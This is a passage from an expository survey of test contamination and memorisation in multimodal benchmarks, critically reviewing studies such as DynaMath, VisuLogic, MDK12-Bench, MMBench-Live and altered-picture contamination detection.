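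MathVerse contains a few accidental repeats that could serve the same purpose. One problem shows two crossing lines, and its text-lite and vision-intensive versions have identical wording and diagrams. If a model gets one right and the other wrong, the difference can only come from variation between runs.

Zou and colleagues also counted the seeds for which a model could solve some variants but gave the same wrong answer to another in every repeated run. These made up 21.8% of the seeds for GPT-4o and 29.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B. One seed question asks whether a V-shaped function is differentiable at $x = 0$, meaning its graph has no sharp corner there. GPT-4o answered correctly when the corner was at zero, but usually still placed the corner there after the program had moved the V sideways.

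This looks like memorisation, though probably of a textbook example rather than a test question. Nearly every calculus textbook uses $|x|$, with its corner at zero, as the standard example of a function that isn't differentiable everywhere. GPT-4o may have relied on that example, or it may have misread where the corner was. Asking it for the corner's coordinates would help to tell which.

Models can also fail consistently because the variants are harder. Random values are rarely as convenient as those in the original circuit. With 11 volts and resistors of 7 and 4 ohms, a model that understands parallel circuits may still make a division error. In an analysis of 169 hard seeds, Zou and colleagues attributed 33.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors to misread figures and 18.9% to calculation. Both kinds of error can depend on the numbers the program generates.

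Human scores could show whether the variants are equally hard, but the ones in the paper aren't detailed enough. Between them, twenty students answered two variants of each seed question, about 50 questions per student, and averaged 77.3%. Nobody answered all ten variants of a question, so the results don't test the abstract's claim that humans, unlike the models, "can reliably apply solution steps to similar problems". With an average of 77.3%, the students might also have had a low worst-case score.

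The worst-case formula doesn't compare the original seed with its variants, so it can't test for memorisation. A clearer sign of memorisation would be a model giving the original's answer to variants where that answer is wrong. Failures mostly on variants with awkward numbers would suggest instead that those variants are harder.

Zou and colleagues did look for repeated answers. One seed question asks for the period of a wave in a graph, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept answering $2\pi$ even when the program stretched or squeezed the wave. They found this behaviour in about seven (4.1%) of the 171 questions they examined. As with the V-shaped graph, $2\pi$ is the textbook answer for an ordinary sine wave, so these seven cases needn't involve a leaked item.

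### Smaller changes and newer models

More recent work has tested how models handle changes that don't affect the correct answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) looks at small changes to images and wording. It also reviews a study in which Chou and colleagues changed the style of images, covered relevant parts of them and had a language model rephrase the questions. They found that models' consistency often didn't match their accuracy. That makes sense, since a model that answers $2\pi$ to every question about waves is perfectly consistent. If all the variants of a question have the same answer, this consistency can look like understanding. The same model would lose most of its points on DynaMath, where the answer can change between variants.

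MATH-Vision-Wild uses photos of MATH-Vision problems on paper and screens. Like MathVerse's vision-only version, it keeps the answers and makes the problems harder to read. MDK12-Bench also alters existing items, which are school exam questions. Ye and colleagues' paired coordinate plots are closer to DynaMath, because moving a point changes the answer. They require a model to get both plots right, which is equivalent to worst-case accuracy with two variants.

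Models now score much higher on the original benchmarks. LLM Reference's *MathVerse* page lists a score of 89.7% on the vision-only version for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro in October 2026, compared with 31.6% for GPT-4V and 66.7% for the students. A model can't reach that score by relying on text outside the image, because there is hardly any. But the problems have been public since 2024, and many of them for longer, so the score alone can't rule out memorisation.

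The best result in LLM Stats' *DynaMath* table is 88.0%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. The table doesn't show whether this is average or worst-case accuracy. A worst-case score of 88% would mean that the model almost never fails on a variant of a question it can solve. With an average of 88%, the worst-case score could be anywhere from 0 to 88%. It would be about 28% if all variants were equally hard and the mistakes were independent.

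Wizwand's *Visual Mathematical Reasoning on DynaMath worst* page lists worst-case scores only for small or older models, not for the leading models of 2026. As of March 2026, OpenMMReasoner, a 7-billion-parameter model, led with 34.9%, just ahead of GPT-4o's 34.5%.

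## Exam and competition questions from the web, old and new

A program can redraw a geometry problem with new numbers, but civil-service puzzles and biology exam questions are much harder to generate automatically. Benchmarks that include such questions usually copy them from the web, so the questions may already be in a model's training data. A few benchmarks use only questions that first appeared after a model's training ended, which the model can't have memorised.

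### Puzzles copied along with their answers

*VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 four-option picture puzzles collected from public websites. The solver has to find the rule behind a row of figures, fold a flat pattern into a box, or track how a shape turns. Scraping software loaded the pages, extracted each question with its answer and removed web code. The team then checked that every picture existed in the right format. To find duplicates, they compared the questions' wording and a "perceptual hash" of each picture, a short fingerprint that barely changes when the file is resized or recompressed. Finally, people reviewed every remaining item.

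These checks remove repeats within the collection, but the question, picture and answer still appear together on the source pages, which is the most complete kind of leak.

The models of early 2025 did little better than chance on the puzzles. GPT-4o scored 26.3% and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro scored 28.1%, while random guessing gave 24.9%. With 1,000 items, a model that only guesses will often score a point or two above or below that. A group of 100 science and engineering graduate students, each given ten puzzles and two to five minutes per puzzle, scored 51.4%. After correction for guessing, the students solved about 35% of the puzzles and GPT-4o about 2%.

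Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe each picture and gave the descriptions to text-only models, which scored between 22.8% and 28.0%. They conclude that reasoning over text isn't enough for these puzzles. But GPT-4o couldn't solve the puzzles even when given the pictures, so its descriptions probably left out details needed to solve them. A text-only model might have solved the puzzles with better descriptions.

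Newer models have closed much of the gap. *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) lists 44.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43.5% for GPT-5.5. It omits GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the best current score may be higher. On another set of abstract picture puzzles, *VRIQ* (2026) reports 70.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort and an average of 26.8% for 17 weaker models.

Xu and colleagues published their data in 2025, which gave later models a second chance to train on the answers. Part of the rise could therefore be memorisation, but a result from Jin and colleagues suggests that much of the difficulty lies elsewhere. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tools to crop and measure the picture, and had it record what it saw as structured data and then run a program on that data. Its score rose from 35.5% to 49.1%. The model's training was the same in both runs, so extra memorised answers can't explain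 the gain.

The improvement was also very uneven. On puzzles about position, such as shapes that move or rotate, the score rose from 38.2% to 68.4%, close to the students' 71.1%. On spatial puzzles, which include folding, it rose only from 37.7% to 39.8%. A program can easily track a square's position once somebody has written down the coordinates, but folding a box is harder to reduce to coordinates. In *VRIQ*, too, the frontier models averaged only 34.6% on three-dimensional puzzles.

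### Public questions can still be hard

Questions with answers on the open web can still be hard for models trained on the web. CFE-Bench's course problems and VisuLogic's launch scores both show this, and two benchmarks that draw on Chinese civil-service exams provide further evidence.

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) took the 600 visual puzzles in *VERIFY* mainly from public questions in China's national civil-service exam, choosing complex ones that require trying several patterns. The best model scored 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. VisReason, from *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), combines civil-service questions with puzzles from other websites, 1,505 in all. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort, scored 47.5%, compared with 71.4% for people.

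One reason is that, as with the primary-school puzzles from Zambia and India, the same wording fits many puzzles, so a model would have to remember the picture. Another is that benchmark authors often change the answer format. For VisReason, graduate students turned the raw material into multiple-choice, fill-in, open-ended and "bounding-box" questions. To answer a bounding-box question, a model has to give the coordinates of a rectangle around the right part of the picture. A spot-the-difference puzzle online probably comes with a solution that circles the differences, but the coordinates didn't exist until an annotator drew the boxes, so even a model that remembered the solution would have to convert it. No model scored above 4.8% on these puzzles, while people scored 77.4%, though some models may have seen the differences and placed the boxes badly. On questions about where a photo was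 taken, which were also public, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.0%, close to the human 80.0%.

Training on similar puzzles didn't help much either. Xu and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-38B, an open model, on 4,296 more puzzles of the same kinds, after removing any overlap with the test. Its score rose from 25.5% to 31.1%, which is probably too large a gain to be chance but still left the model 20 points behind the students.

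### What a score near chance rules out

The opposite inference, that a model with a chance-level score can't have trained on the questions, doesn't hold either, because contamination doesn't guarantee memorisation.

A low score limits how many answers a model can have memorised in a usable form. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know an answer, the share it recalls can't be higher than its score after correction for guessing. For GPT-4o on VisuLogic, that limit is 2%, or about 6% allowing for chance variation in the score. So GPT-4o could recall very few of the 1,000 answers, even if all of them were in its training data.

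This limit depends on how well the model guesses. Examiners write wrong options to attract hasty candidates, and these options may attract models too. In a letter puzzle described by Bi and colleagues, models looked for a pattern in the letters themselves and missed one in their lines and shapes. If such traps lower the success rate on unknown items to 20%, GPT-4o could have memorised about 8% of the answers to reach its score of 26.3%. VERIFY's best score, 21.7%, could be a sign of such traps, although with 600 items it may also be due to chance.

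This reasoning doesn't apply to a high score, because a model that scores 90% could have solved the puzzles or remembered them. To tell which, we need questions that the model can't have seen.

### The same exam in different years

Many exams have a new edition every year with the same syllabus and format. A model whose training ended in 2024 may have been trained on the 2023 paper but not the 2025 one. A much lower score on the 2025 paper could mean that the model had memorised parts of the older one.

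It could also mean that the 2025 paper was harder. Examiners try to keep the standard constant, but they can't try a paper out on the whole country first, and the topics change. Past candidates' average marks help a little in comparing difficulty, but the candidates change each year, and what is hard for them may not be hard for a model.

A second model with later training gives a better comparison. In an invented example, model A's training ended in 2024 and model B's in 2026:

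| | 2023 paper | 2025 paper | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Model B | 82% | 76% | 6 points |

Model B could have seen both papers. If it gained equally from each, its drop of 6 points measures how much harder the 2025 paper was. The remaining 6 points of model A's drop then come from its having seen the older paper. This assumes that a harder paper lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which fails when one of them scores close to 100%. It also assumes that the examiners didn't reuse old questions, and that we know when each model's training ended.

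### Ten years of school exams

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) gathered 5.8 million school exam questions from open repositories for *MDK12-Bench*, which contains the largest comparison by date. Automatic rules cut these to 4.2 million, checks by GPT-4o to 0.6 million, and teachers' reviews to 0.2 million. After further processing, 141,320 questions remained, 45% of them with pictures. Each is labelled with its subject, difficulty level and exam year, from 2016 to 2025.

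Models were less accurate on the newest exams than on the oldest, by 12.3 points for easy questions, 13.4 for medium and 11.6 for hard. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer exams contain new concepts and wording that models have met less often in training.

The detailed results don't fit this explanation well. The supplement to the preprint, *MDK12-Bench* (2025), has yearly scores for five models. Averaged over the five, they are:

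| Exam year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 69% | 64% | 58% | 71% | 61% | 58% | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 67% | 64% | 67% | 57% | 59% | 53% | 57% | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| Hard | 55% | 66% | 53% | 47% | 47% | 43% | 48% | 43% | 42% | 52% |

All five models were released by early 2025, so they can hardly have trained on most of that year's exams. If memorisation had been raising their scores on earlier papers, we'd expect lower scores in 2025 at every difficulty level. The average score fell by 10 points on easy questions, barely changed on medium ones and rose by 11 on hard ones, where all five models improved. The most likely reason for this shared improvement is that the hard questions selected for 2025 were easier than those from earlier years.

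Most of the drop in scores on hard questions is between the 2017 and 2021 papers, years before any of the models came out. Memorisation of the older papers could still account for some of it. But the breakdown is only by difficulty and year, so it doesn't show whether later papers have more mathematics and physics, where models did worst, or more questions with pictures. Either change would lower scores without any memorisation.

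The yearly figures also seem unreliable. For hard questions, the table gives a gap of 2.5 points between 2016 and 2025, while the published figure is 11.6, though that may cover other models. On medium questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 24 points between 2024 and 2025, while QVQ-72B, from the same developer, lost 15. Such a large difference between related models on the same exams suggests that there were very few questions or that the scoring was faulty.

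### Altered pictures and wording

Zhou and colleagues also tested models on altered versions of the exam questions. They changed each picture by adding a border, by inverting the colours and adding noise, or by having an image generator change the style. They changed the text by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing, or converting the question to another format, such as multiple-choice to fill-in-the-blank. A GPT-based judge discarded versions whose meaning had changed significantly.

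Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 58.1% to 41.6% and GPT-4o from 51.2% to 40.9%, while the small Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 27.3% to 26.1%. The average drop for the six models is 11.4 points, although Zhou and colleagues give 13.7 in their text. They see overfitting to training data as one possible cause of the drop.

This is a paired comparison, but several of the changes make the questions harder for everyone. Inverting the colours can confuse a question about a chemical indicator or a shaded map, and noise can hide a small label. Converting a multiple-choice question to fill-in removes the options, a change that lowered models' scores by 37 points in the *DatBench* test. Zhou and colleagues don't report how people did on the altered questions.

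Tests of the separate changes on one small model, InternVL2.5-8B, are more useful. The *MDK12-Bench* preprint reports that the three picture changes together lowered the model's accuracy by 12.7% and the three text changes by 18.6%, and describes this as evidence that models rely more on text than on pictures. It would be good to know how much of the 18.6% comes from paraphrasing. A paraphrase leaves the task almost unchanged, so a large drop would be a reason to suspect memorised wording. The preprint names paraphrasing as especially harmful, but under the label it uses elsewhere for the change of format.

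### Kangaroo tests

Math Kangaroo is an international multiple-choice competition for schoolchildren. Many of its problems need a picture and very little formal mathematics. Its past papers are online, so they are another way to test whether public questions are easy.

Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs*, tested nine models on test papers from 2014 to 2024 in English, French, Spanish and Catalan. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, answered 75.9% of the problems without pictures and 45.4% of those with pictures. GPT-4o scored 65.3% and 40.2%. Both kinds of problem come from the same test papers and had been public for equally long, so time online can't explain Gemini's 30-point gap, although leaked text may have helped more with the text-only problems.

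Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used newer problems, from the 2025 competition, in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They run MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics. They chose the Albanian edition because its pictures were the clearest, translated it into English, and turned each of the 168 problems into a single image containing the text, the figure and the five options. As in the photo version of MMMU-Pro, a model has to read the question from the image.

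On the 168 Kangaroo problems, GPT-5.5 scored 94.9%, GPT-5.4 92.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 72.3%. The gap between the first two is too small to show which is better with this many problems. Dekoninck and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 also scored 97% on AIME and HMMT, two competitions for strong high-school students that are far harder for people than Kangaroo. By human standards, its visual reasoning was weaker than its other mathematics. Models often failed on problems that a person would solve by looking, apparently because they first tried to describe the picture in words.

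The 168 problems fall into six grade groups of roughly 30, but the results table gives only one visual score per model. The older papers offer some evidence on age. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51% on the English paper for ages 8 to 10 and 43.2% on the French one for ages 10 to 11. It scored 70.6% on the Spanish paper for ages 15 to 16 and 67% on the Catalan one for ages 17 to 18. These scores include problems without pictures, and the papers come from different countries, so the comparison is rough. Still, the model did worse on the papers for younger children, perhaps because those rely more on pictures, which suggests that grade level is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model.

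The 2025 problems were new when MathArena added them, but GPT-5.5 came out about a year after the competition and could have trained on them. Translating the problems from Albanian gives limited protection against this, because the participating countries choose the problems jointly and publish them in their own languages.

### Retiring the competitions

MathArena has retired all its competition sets, including Kangaroo 2025, because of saturation and worries about contamination. Its current questions come from recent mathematics papers on arXiv. Two of its three benchmarks normally have a new edition every month and the third every quarter, and older editions drop out of the ranking.

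This steady supply lets researchers repeat the comparison by date. Dekoninck and colleagues report that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent". This is real evidence against a large effect of contamination. If models gained much from questions that were already public, they would score higher on the earlier editions, and the difference would be hard to miss across many models and months.

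But the finding rests on text-only questions. MathArena's only visual set, Kangaroo, has no second edition to compare it with. The 2026 competition would provide one, and models released between the two editions would be the most interesting to test.

The questions in the earlier editions had also been public for only a short time. Developers usually stop collecting training data some months before releasing a model, so the data may not include an edition published just before the release. Even if it did, few copies of the questions would exist. A Kangaroo problem from 2014 has had more than a decade to appear in practice books and on solution sites.

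Small leaks would also be easy to miss. The three active editions of ArXivMath, the benchmark of questions with a single final answer, have about 50 questions each. For a model with 85% accuracy, chance alone can produce a difference of about 7 points between two such editions. Editions also vary in difficulty. All five models in the main results table scored lower in October 2026 than in September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64.2% to 45.7%.

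### New pictures for an old benchmark

A benchmark built from exams can take new questions from each new edition, but most benchmarks have no examiners to write them. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of new editions for MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual abilities, from recognising a scene to reasoning about physical relations.

For each task in the old benchmark, their software first has a model look at a sample of items and list what the pictures have in common. Questions about spatial relations, for instance, often use maps. The software then searches for new pictures on chosen websites, through Google's image search (limited to uploads from the past year) and among recent uploads to Flickr. A second model checks the first ten results of each search. If fewer than seven suit the task, it explains what is wrong with the others and the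 software revises the search terms, for up to three rounds.

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash then write a question, an answer and a plan for checking the answer. Other programs carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating distances or reading text. Finally, a language model that isn't given the picture has to reach the same answer from their output. This process produced 5,900 new items in one to two hours for about $30. When people checked samples, 96.06% of the answers were correct.

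To keep the new version comparable with the old one, Liu and colleagues hold constant the tasks, the balance between them, the number of options and the typical pictures. This doesn't directly control difficulty, because a new map can be more cluttered than an old one and the wrong options can be more or less tempting.

Liu and colleagues mainly check whether models keep their relative positions. Across six models, average scores on the two versions correlate at 0.89 and rankings at 0.83, but scores on individual tasks correlate at only 0.52. The correlation between averages can't show that difficulty stayed the same, because it would be 1 even if every model scored ten points higher on the new version. Human scores on both versions would be better evidence.

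The choice of models in the pipeline affects the ranking too. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL in place of GPT, five of the six models lost between 2 and 3 points. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained 2 and moved from third place to first. It belongs to the same family as the models used in the rebuild, so the new version's pictures or questions may suit it better.

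The team looked for memorisation by comparing a model's confidence in its answers to an original question and to a paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should be more confident on the exact wording. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average difference was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on MMBench-Live, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both differences are statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues interpret the smaller one as a weaker sign of memorisation.

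Memorisation can't explain the 0.0060, though, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B came out months before GPT-5 mini, which helped to write the new questions. Something else, perhaps slightly awkward paraphrases, must make the model less confident. If the same thing happens on MMBench, memorisation could explain only about half of the difference there.

Another result gives reason to doubt the measure. When Liu and colleagues applied it to versions of the old benchmark with edited pictures, the differences were around 0.04, more than three times the figure for the unedited items, even though changing a picture shouldn't make a model remember the question better. They caution that the method mainly detects memorised text and can't establish whether a benchmark has leaked.

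New pictures also don't guarantee new content. One item in MMBench-Live shows the glass pyramid at the Louvre and asks which landmark it is. The photo may be recent, but any large model has trained on thousands of other photos of the pyramid.

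## What happens when test questions leak into training data

As with MMBench-Live's confidence test, outsiders can't verify the results of most memorisation checks because they don't know what the models trained on. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, avoided this problem by causing the leak themselves. They trained two small open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on a benchmark's pictures, questions and answers. Each model made one, two or three passes over the test, since developers rarely make more than three at this stage of training. The team then looked for a method that would flag the contaminated models but not the originals.

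### A new picture with a new answer

The team used RealWorldQA, whose questions are about photos of real scenes, and MMStar. Both benchmarks are meant to contain only questions that nobody can answer without the picture.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* describes how MMStar's creators tried to exclude questions that models could answer without the pictures. They collected items from existing benchmarks and gave only the text of the questions to eight language models. They dropped any question that more than two models answered correctly, because either it didn't need its picture or the models might have seen it in training. Human reviewers then chose 1,500 of the remaining items to cover six broad abilities and 18 narrower ones.

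This strict rule must have removed many good items, because if eight models guessed at random among four options, more than two of them would be right on about 32% of questions. The eight language models also never saw the pictures, so an item that had leaked together with its picture could pass.

Park and colleagues altered the pictures so that a different option became correct. One RealWorldQA item shows a road sign and asks whether the speed limit is 25, 35 or 45; the correct answer is 35. Their software picks a new answer at random, here 45. Given the question and both answers, GPT-4o describes a picture in which the new answer would be correct. An image generator called Flux then draws that picture, while an add-on called ControlNet makes it follow outlines traced from the original photo, so the layout of the scene stays the same. A model that uses the new picture should answer 45, while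 one that repeats a memorized answer will answer 35.

The generator often fails, especially with lettering and complicated shapes, so the team checked the new pictures by hand. They kept an item only if its question still had one clear answer, regardless of how good the picture looked. This left 440 of the 765 RealWorldQA items and about a third of MMStar's 1,500 (the paper gives both 478 and 495). The surviving MMStar items are a little easier than the rest. The untouched LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 37.8% on their original versions and 32.9% on the full set.

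When the team replaced the human checkers for RealWorldQA with OpenAI's o3, o3 kept only 294 items. It rejected 187 that people had accepted and accepted 41 that people had rejected. The contaminated models still did worse on the altered pictures, so the method doesn't depend on exactly which items are kept.

### Scores before and after the leak

The table shows each model's results on the original and altered versions of the same benchmark items, before the leak and after three training passes over that benchmark. The team retrained the language part of Qwen2-VL-7B. For LLaVA, they used LoRA, which needs less compute and trains a small set of added weights.

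| Model | MMStar | Altered MMStar | RealWorldQA | Altered RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untouched | 62.0% | 78.2% | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the test | 99.0% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, untouched | 37.8% | 69.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained on the test | 54.3% | 38.2% | 79.6% | 44.8% |

The paper also reports 99.0% and 56.0% for a model trained on a mixture of six benchmarks, but its detailed table for MMStar alone gives 97.2% and 49.1%. The drop is more than 40 points with either pair of figures.

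A model that answered entirely from memory would score zero on the altered items, because every stored answer is now wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B scored nearly perfectly on the originals and still got about half of the altered items right, so it must still have been using many of the pictures. But it did much worse on the altered items than it had before the training. Some of its new mistakes must be memorized answers, and others may come from general damage to its ability to read images. Counting how many of the wrong answers match the original correct answers would separate these two causes, which the accuracy scores alone cannot do.

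The altered MMStar items are also much easier than the originals for a model that has seen neither set. The uncontaminated LLaVA scored more than 31 points higher on the altered items. GPT-4o's descriptions emphasise the detail needed to answer the question, so a tiny road sign in the original can become large and legible in the altered version. Park and colleagues welcome this because they flag any model that scores lower on the altered items, and an uncontaminated model is unlikely to score lower on easier questions.

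The rule can miss a small leak. Suppose a leak had raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 62% to 72% on the original MMStar items and lowered it from 78% to 73% on the altered ones. The model would still do slightly better on the altered items, so the rule would not flag it. On RealWorldQA, the rule is more likely to make the opposite mistake and flag a model that was never trained on the test questions. Without a leak, Qwen2-VL-7B answered only four more of the 440 questions correctly in their altered form than in the original. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so a model with no leak could easily score slightly lower on the altered items.

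NaturalBench contains pairs of real photos for which the same question has different answers. Researchers trained LLaVA on one half of the pairs and tested it on both halves. Before this training, the model scored about 66% on each half. After three passes through the training half, one version scored 98.6% on that half but fell to 52.7% on the other. Easier pictures or flaws in generated images can't explain the fall, because the photos are real and the original model found both halves about equally hard.

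### Reworded questions, and a leak that didn't help

Developers who remove exact copies of test questions from training data may still miss reworded ones. To imitate this, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. They then trained the models on the selected paraphrases.

Rewording the questions made almost no difference for Qwen2-VL-7B. After three training passes over the paraphrased MMStar, it scored 98.0% on the original items and 54.3% on the altered ones. So a leak can raise a model's score even if the model never saw the exact wording of the questions.

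Training LLaVA on paraphrased test questions raised its score more than training it on exact copies, and the leak was harder to detect because the score fell less on altered questions. With ordinary training instead of LoRA, three passes over exact copies brought LLaVA to 53.5% on the original questions, and it scored 14.6 points lower on the altered ones. After three passes over the paraphrases, it scored 62.4% on the originals and 4.4 points lower on the altered questions. After one pass over the paraphrases, the drop was 1.2 points, or six questions, which could be chance.

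In another run, the team tried to imitate a leak in earlier training. They mixed RealWorldQA into the 665,000 general examples that teach LLaVA to follow instructions about images, and trained a model on the whole collection once. Only about one example in 870 was a test item. (The paper calls this pretraining, but the language model inside LLaVA had already finished its text training, so the run says nothing about a question copied from a homework forum.)

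The leak didn't raise the model's score on the 440 original items. It answered 51.8% correctly, one question fewer than the unmodified LLaVA (52.1%). On the altered items it answered 50.0% correctly, 28 questions fewer than the unmodified LLaVA (56.4%).

The model counts as contaminated under the team's rule because 50.0% is lower than 51.8%, but the difference is only eight questions. The gap of 28 questions is better evidence, but the comparison seems to be with the released LLaVA, and two training runs can differ by a few points without any leak. A second run on the same 665,000 examples, without the test items, would have shown how large that variation is. If the effect is real, it is strange, because what the model learned from each item misled it when the picture changed but didn't help it with the original picture. The leak did not inflate the model's benchmark score, so it did no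 harm for readers who only want to know what the score means.

### Checks that leave the right answer alone

Park and colleagues also tried other detection methods on the same contaminated models. Most gave the wrong verdict on at least some of them.

MMStar measures leakage by how far a multimodal model's blind score, obtained without images, exceeds its language model's score. Sphinx-X-MoE's results suggested that this excess can arise because the multimodal model declines fewer questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reports an even clearer case, in which Yi-VL-34B scored 68.6% blind on ScienceQA, 15.0 points above its language model's 53.6%. Given two example questions to imitate, the same language model scored 67.9%, closing almost all of the gap. Legitimate training on similar questions would also raise the blind score, as it raised the chart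 models' scores on their old tests.

Those are possible false alarms. The deliberate leak also let Park and colleagues look for misses, using a copy of the model from before the leak as the baseline. After three passes with ordinary training, LLaVA's score on MMStar rose from 37.8% to 50.7%, but its blind score fell from 19.4% to 8.7%. Both blind scores are below chance, so the model probably gave no usable answer to many questions. It had learned the answers with the pictures and didn't produce them without the pictures.

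Another method, CircularEval, rotates the answer options and gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. This should expose a model that has memorised the letter of the correct option. The original LLaVA lost 11.7 points under rotation, while the contaminated version, given three passes of LoRA training, rose from 54.3% to 55.6%. (A stricter rule shouldn't raise a score, so the contaminated model's two runs probably differed in some other way too.) It held up better than the original, presumably because it had memorised the text of the answers, such as "6 amperes", rather than their letters.

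A third method makes the question easier by replacing the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. In the circuit item, "6 amperes" might appear beside "Iowa" and "a school bus". An uncontaminated model should improve a great deal, and the method's inventors expected a contaminated one to score lower than before. On MMStar, the uncontaminated LLaVA gained 34 points. The contaminated versions also improved, but by less, between 1 and 21 points.

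All three methods leave the correct answer unchanged, so a model that has memorized it still earns the point. DynaMath's variants avoid this problem for mathematics by changing the numbers, and the altered pictures avoid it for photos.

Methods that look for memorised wording did no better. One hides part of the text and checks whether the model can restore it. LLaVA's success rate on MMStar should have risen after three training passes over the benchmark, but it fell from 14.5% to about 3%. The training probably rewarded the model for giving the answer rather than for reproducing the question.

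The comparison is slightly unfair to the competing methods, because Park and colleagues wrote the requirements as well as the winning method. One requirement is that a detector must work without a clean copy of the model. With a clean copy, the easier methods would have distinguished LLaVA's contaminated versions from the original quite well. But the requirement is reasonable, because nobody has a clean copy of a commercial model.

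### Shuffled options in twelve models

The paper also marks the tests of Song and colleagues as failures, without reporting their scores. It calls them "image masking" and option shuffling, but the first label is wrong because the tests hide words in captions, not parts of images.

The shuffling test moves the correct answer to a different place in the list of options and measures how far the model's score falls. The caption test rewords a picture's caption by translating it into Chinese and back, then hides one important word in each version for the model to fill in. A model that restores the word more often in original captions than in reworded ones was probably trained on the originals.

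Song and colleagues also deliberately added 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to the training data of a LLaVA model, placing them early, in the middle or late. The leak raised the model's score by an average of 9.0 points with the options in their original order and 5.9 points with the options shuffled. Shuffling did expose the leak, since the contaminated models lost 2.1 to 3.4 points and the clean one lost nothing. But about two thirds of the gain remained after shuffling, so the drop greatly understates how much the leak inflated the score. In the caption test, the contaminated models lost 3.4 to 6.1 points and the clean one lost 0.9.

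The team then tested twelve models from before 2025 on five benchmarks and concluded that contamination was widespread, especially among proprietary models and on older benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop when the answer options were shuffled, losing 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions. It lost 2.4 points on the test questions. On MMStar, nine of the twelve models did slightly better with the options shuffled, and the other three lost at most 1.2 points.

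The 5.3-point fall is too large to be chance, but it could have a cause other than memory. For example, the model may prefer the first option, and more of the right answers may originally have been listed first. Most of the other falls are tiny. The team calls a fall of 0.2 points "minor leakage", but that is only two out of 1,000 MMStar questions.

The shuffling test can also miss known exposure. According to Song and colleagues, the developers of InternVL2 used ScienceQA in its training. InternVL2-8B scored 94.1% on ScienceQA's training questions before shuffling and 93.9% after.

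Another measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before shuffling and wrongly afterwards. A high share is taken as a sign that individual items have leaked. On MMStar, fuyu-8b had the highest share, at 17.7%, and the lowest score, at 28.2%. A model that guesses at random among four options would be right and then wrong 18.75% of the time (0.25 × 0.75), so fuyu-8b's share is about what guessing would produce.

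The team attributes the small drops on MMStar to its being the newest of the multiple-choice sets at the time. But its items came from older benchmarks, and its creators had already removed those that language models could answer without the images. The small drops may owe more to that filtering than to MMStar's release date.

The team also tested whether the leak could lie in the language models' earlier text training. They gave MMStar questions without pictures to six language models used inside the multimodal ones, and told them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B, and the team interprets correct answers as signs of contamination. Without the instruction, LLaMA2-7B scored 44.8%. That is hard to believe, because the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5-7B scored only 38.9% on the same benchmark with the pictures. A fault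 in the scoring seems more likely.

### How far the altered pictures can take us

The altered-picture test is the most convincing of these methods, but it works only on items that depend on their picture. Many MMMU items can be answered from the text alone, and changing the map shown with a question like "What is the capital of Nebraska?" would not change the answer. The test also needs an image generator that can draw the change. Generators are worst at drawing small labels and exact shapes, which determine the answer in circuit and geometry diagrams. For such items, a program that redraws the figure is a better tool.

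The signal of contamination is weaker when the model has to write its answer. In one experiment, Park and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe a picture and had GPT-4o judge which of two captions better matched the description. Their rule missed three of the twelve contaminated versions, all of which had been trained for a single pass over the data.

The known leaks all involved open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The team also ran the altered RealWorldQA on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models, and all four did better on the altered pictures than on the originals. The paper assumes that none of the four had trained on the test questions and counts this result as support for the method. But the result would look the same if one of them had trained on the questions and the method had missed it.

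Later training may hide a leak, too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that the accuracy of detectors for text-only models fell towards chance after a short period of further training, although much of the score inflation remained. Correcting a score is also difficult, even when a leak is known. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, showed for text-only models that a correction can restore the correct average while lowering scores too much on some questions and too little on others.

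### Searching the training data itself

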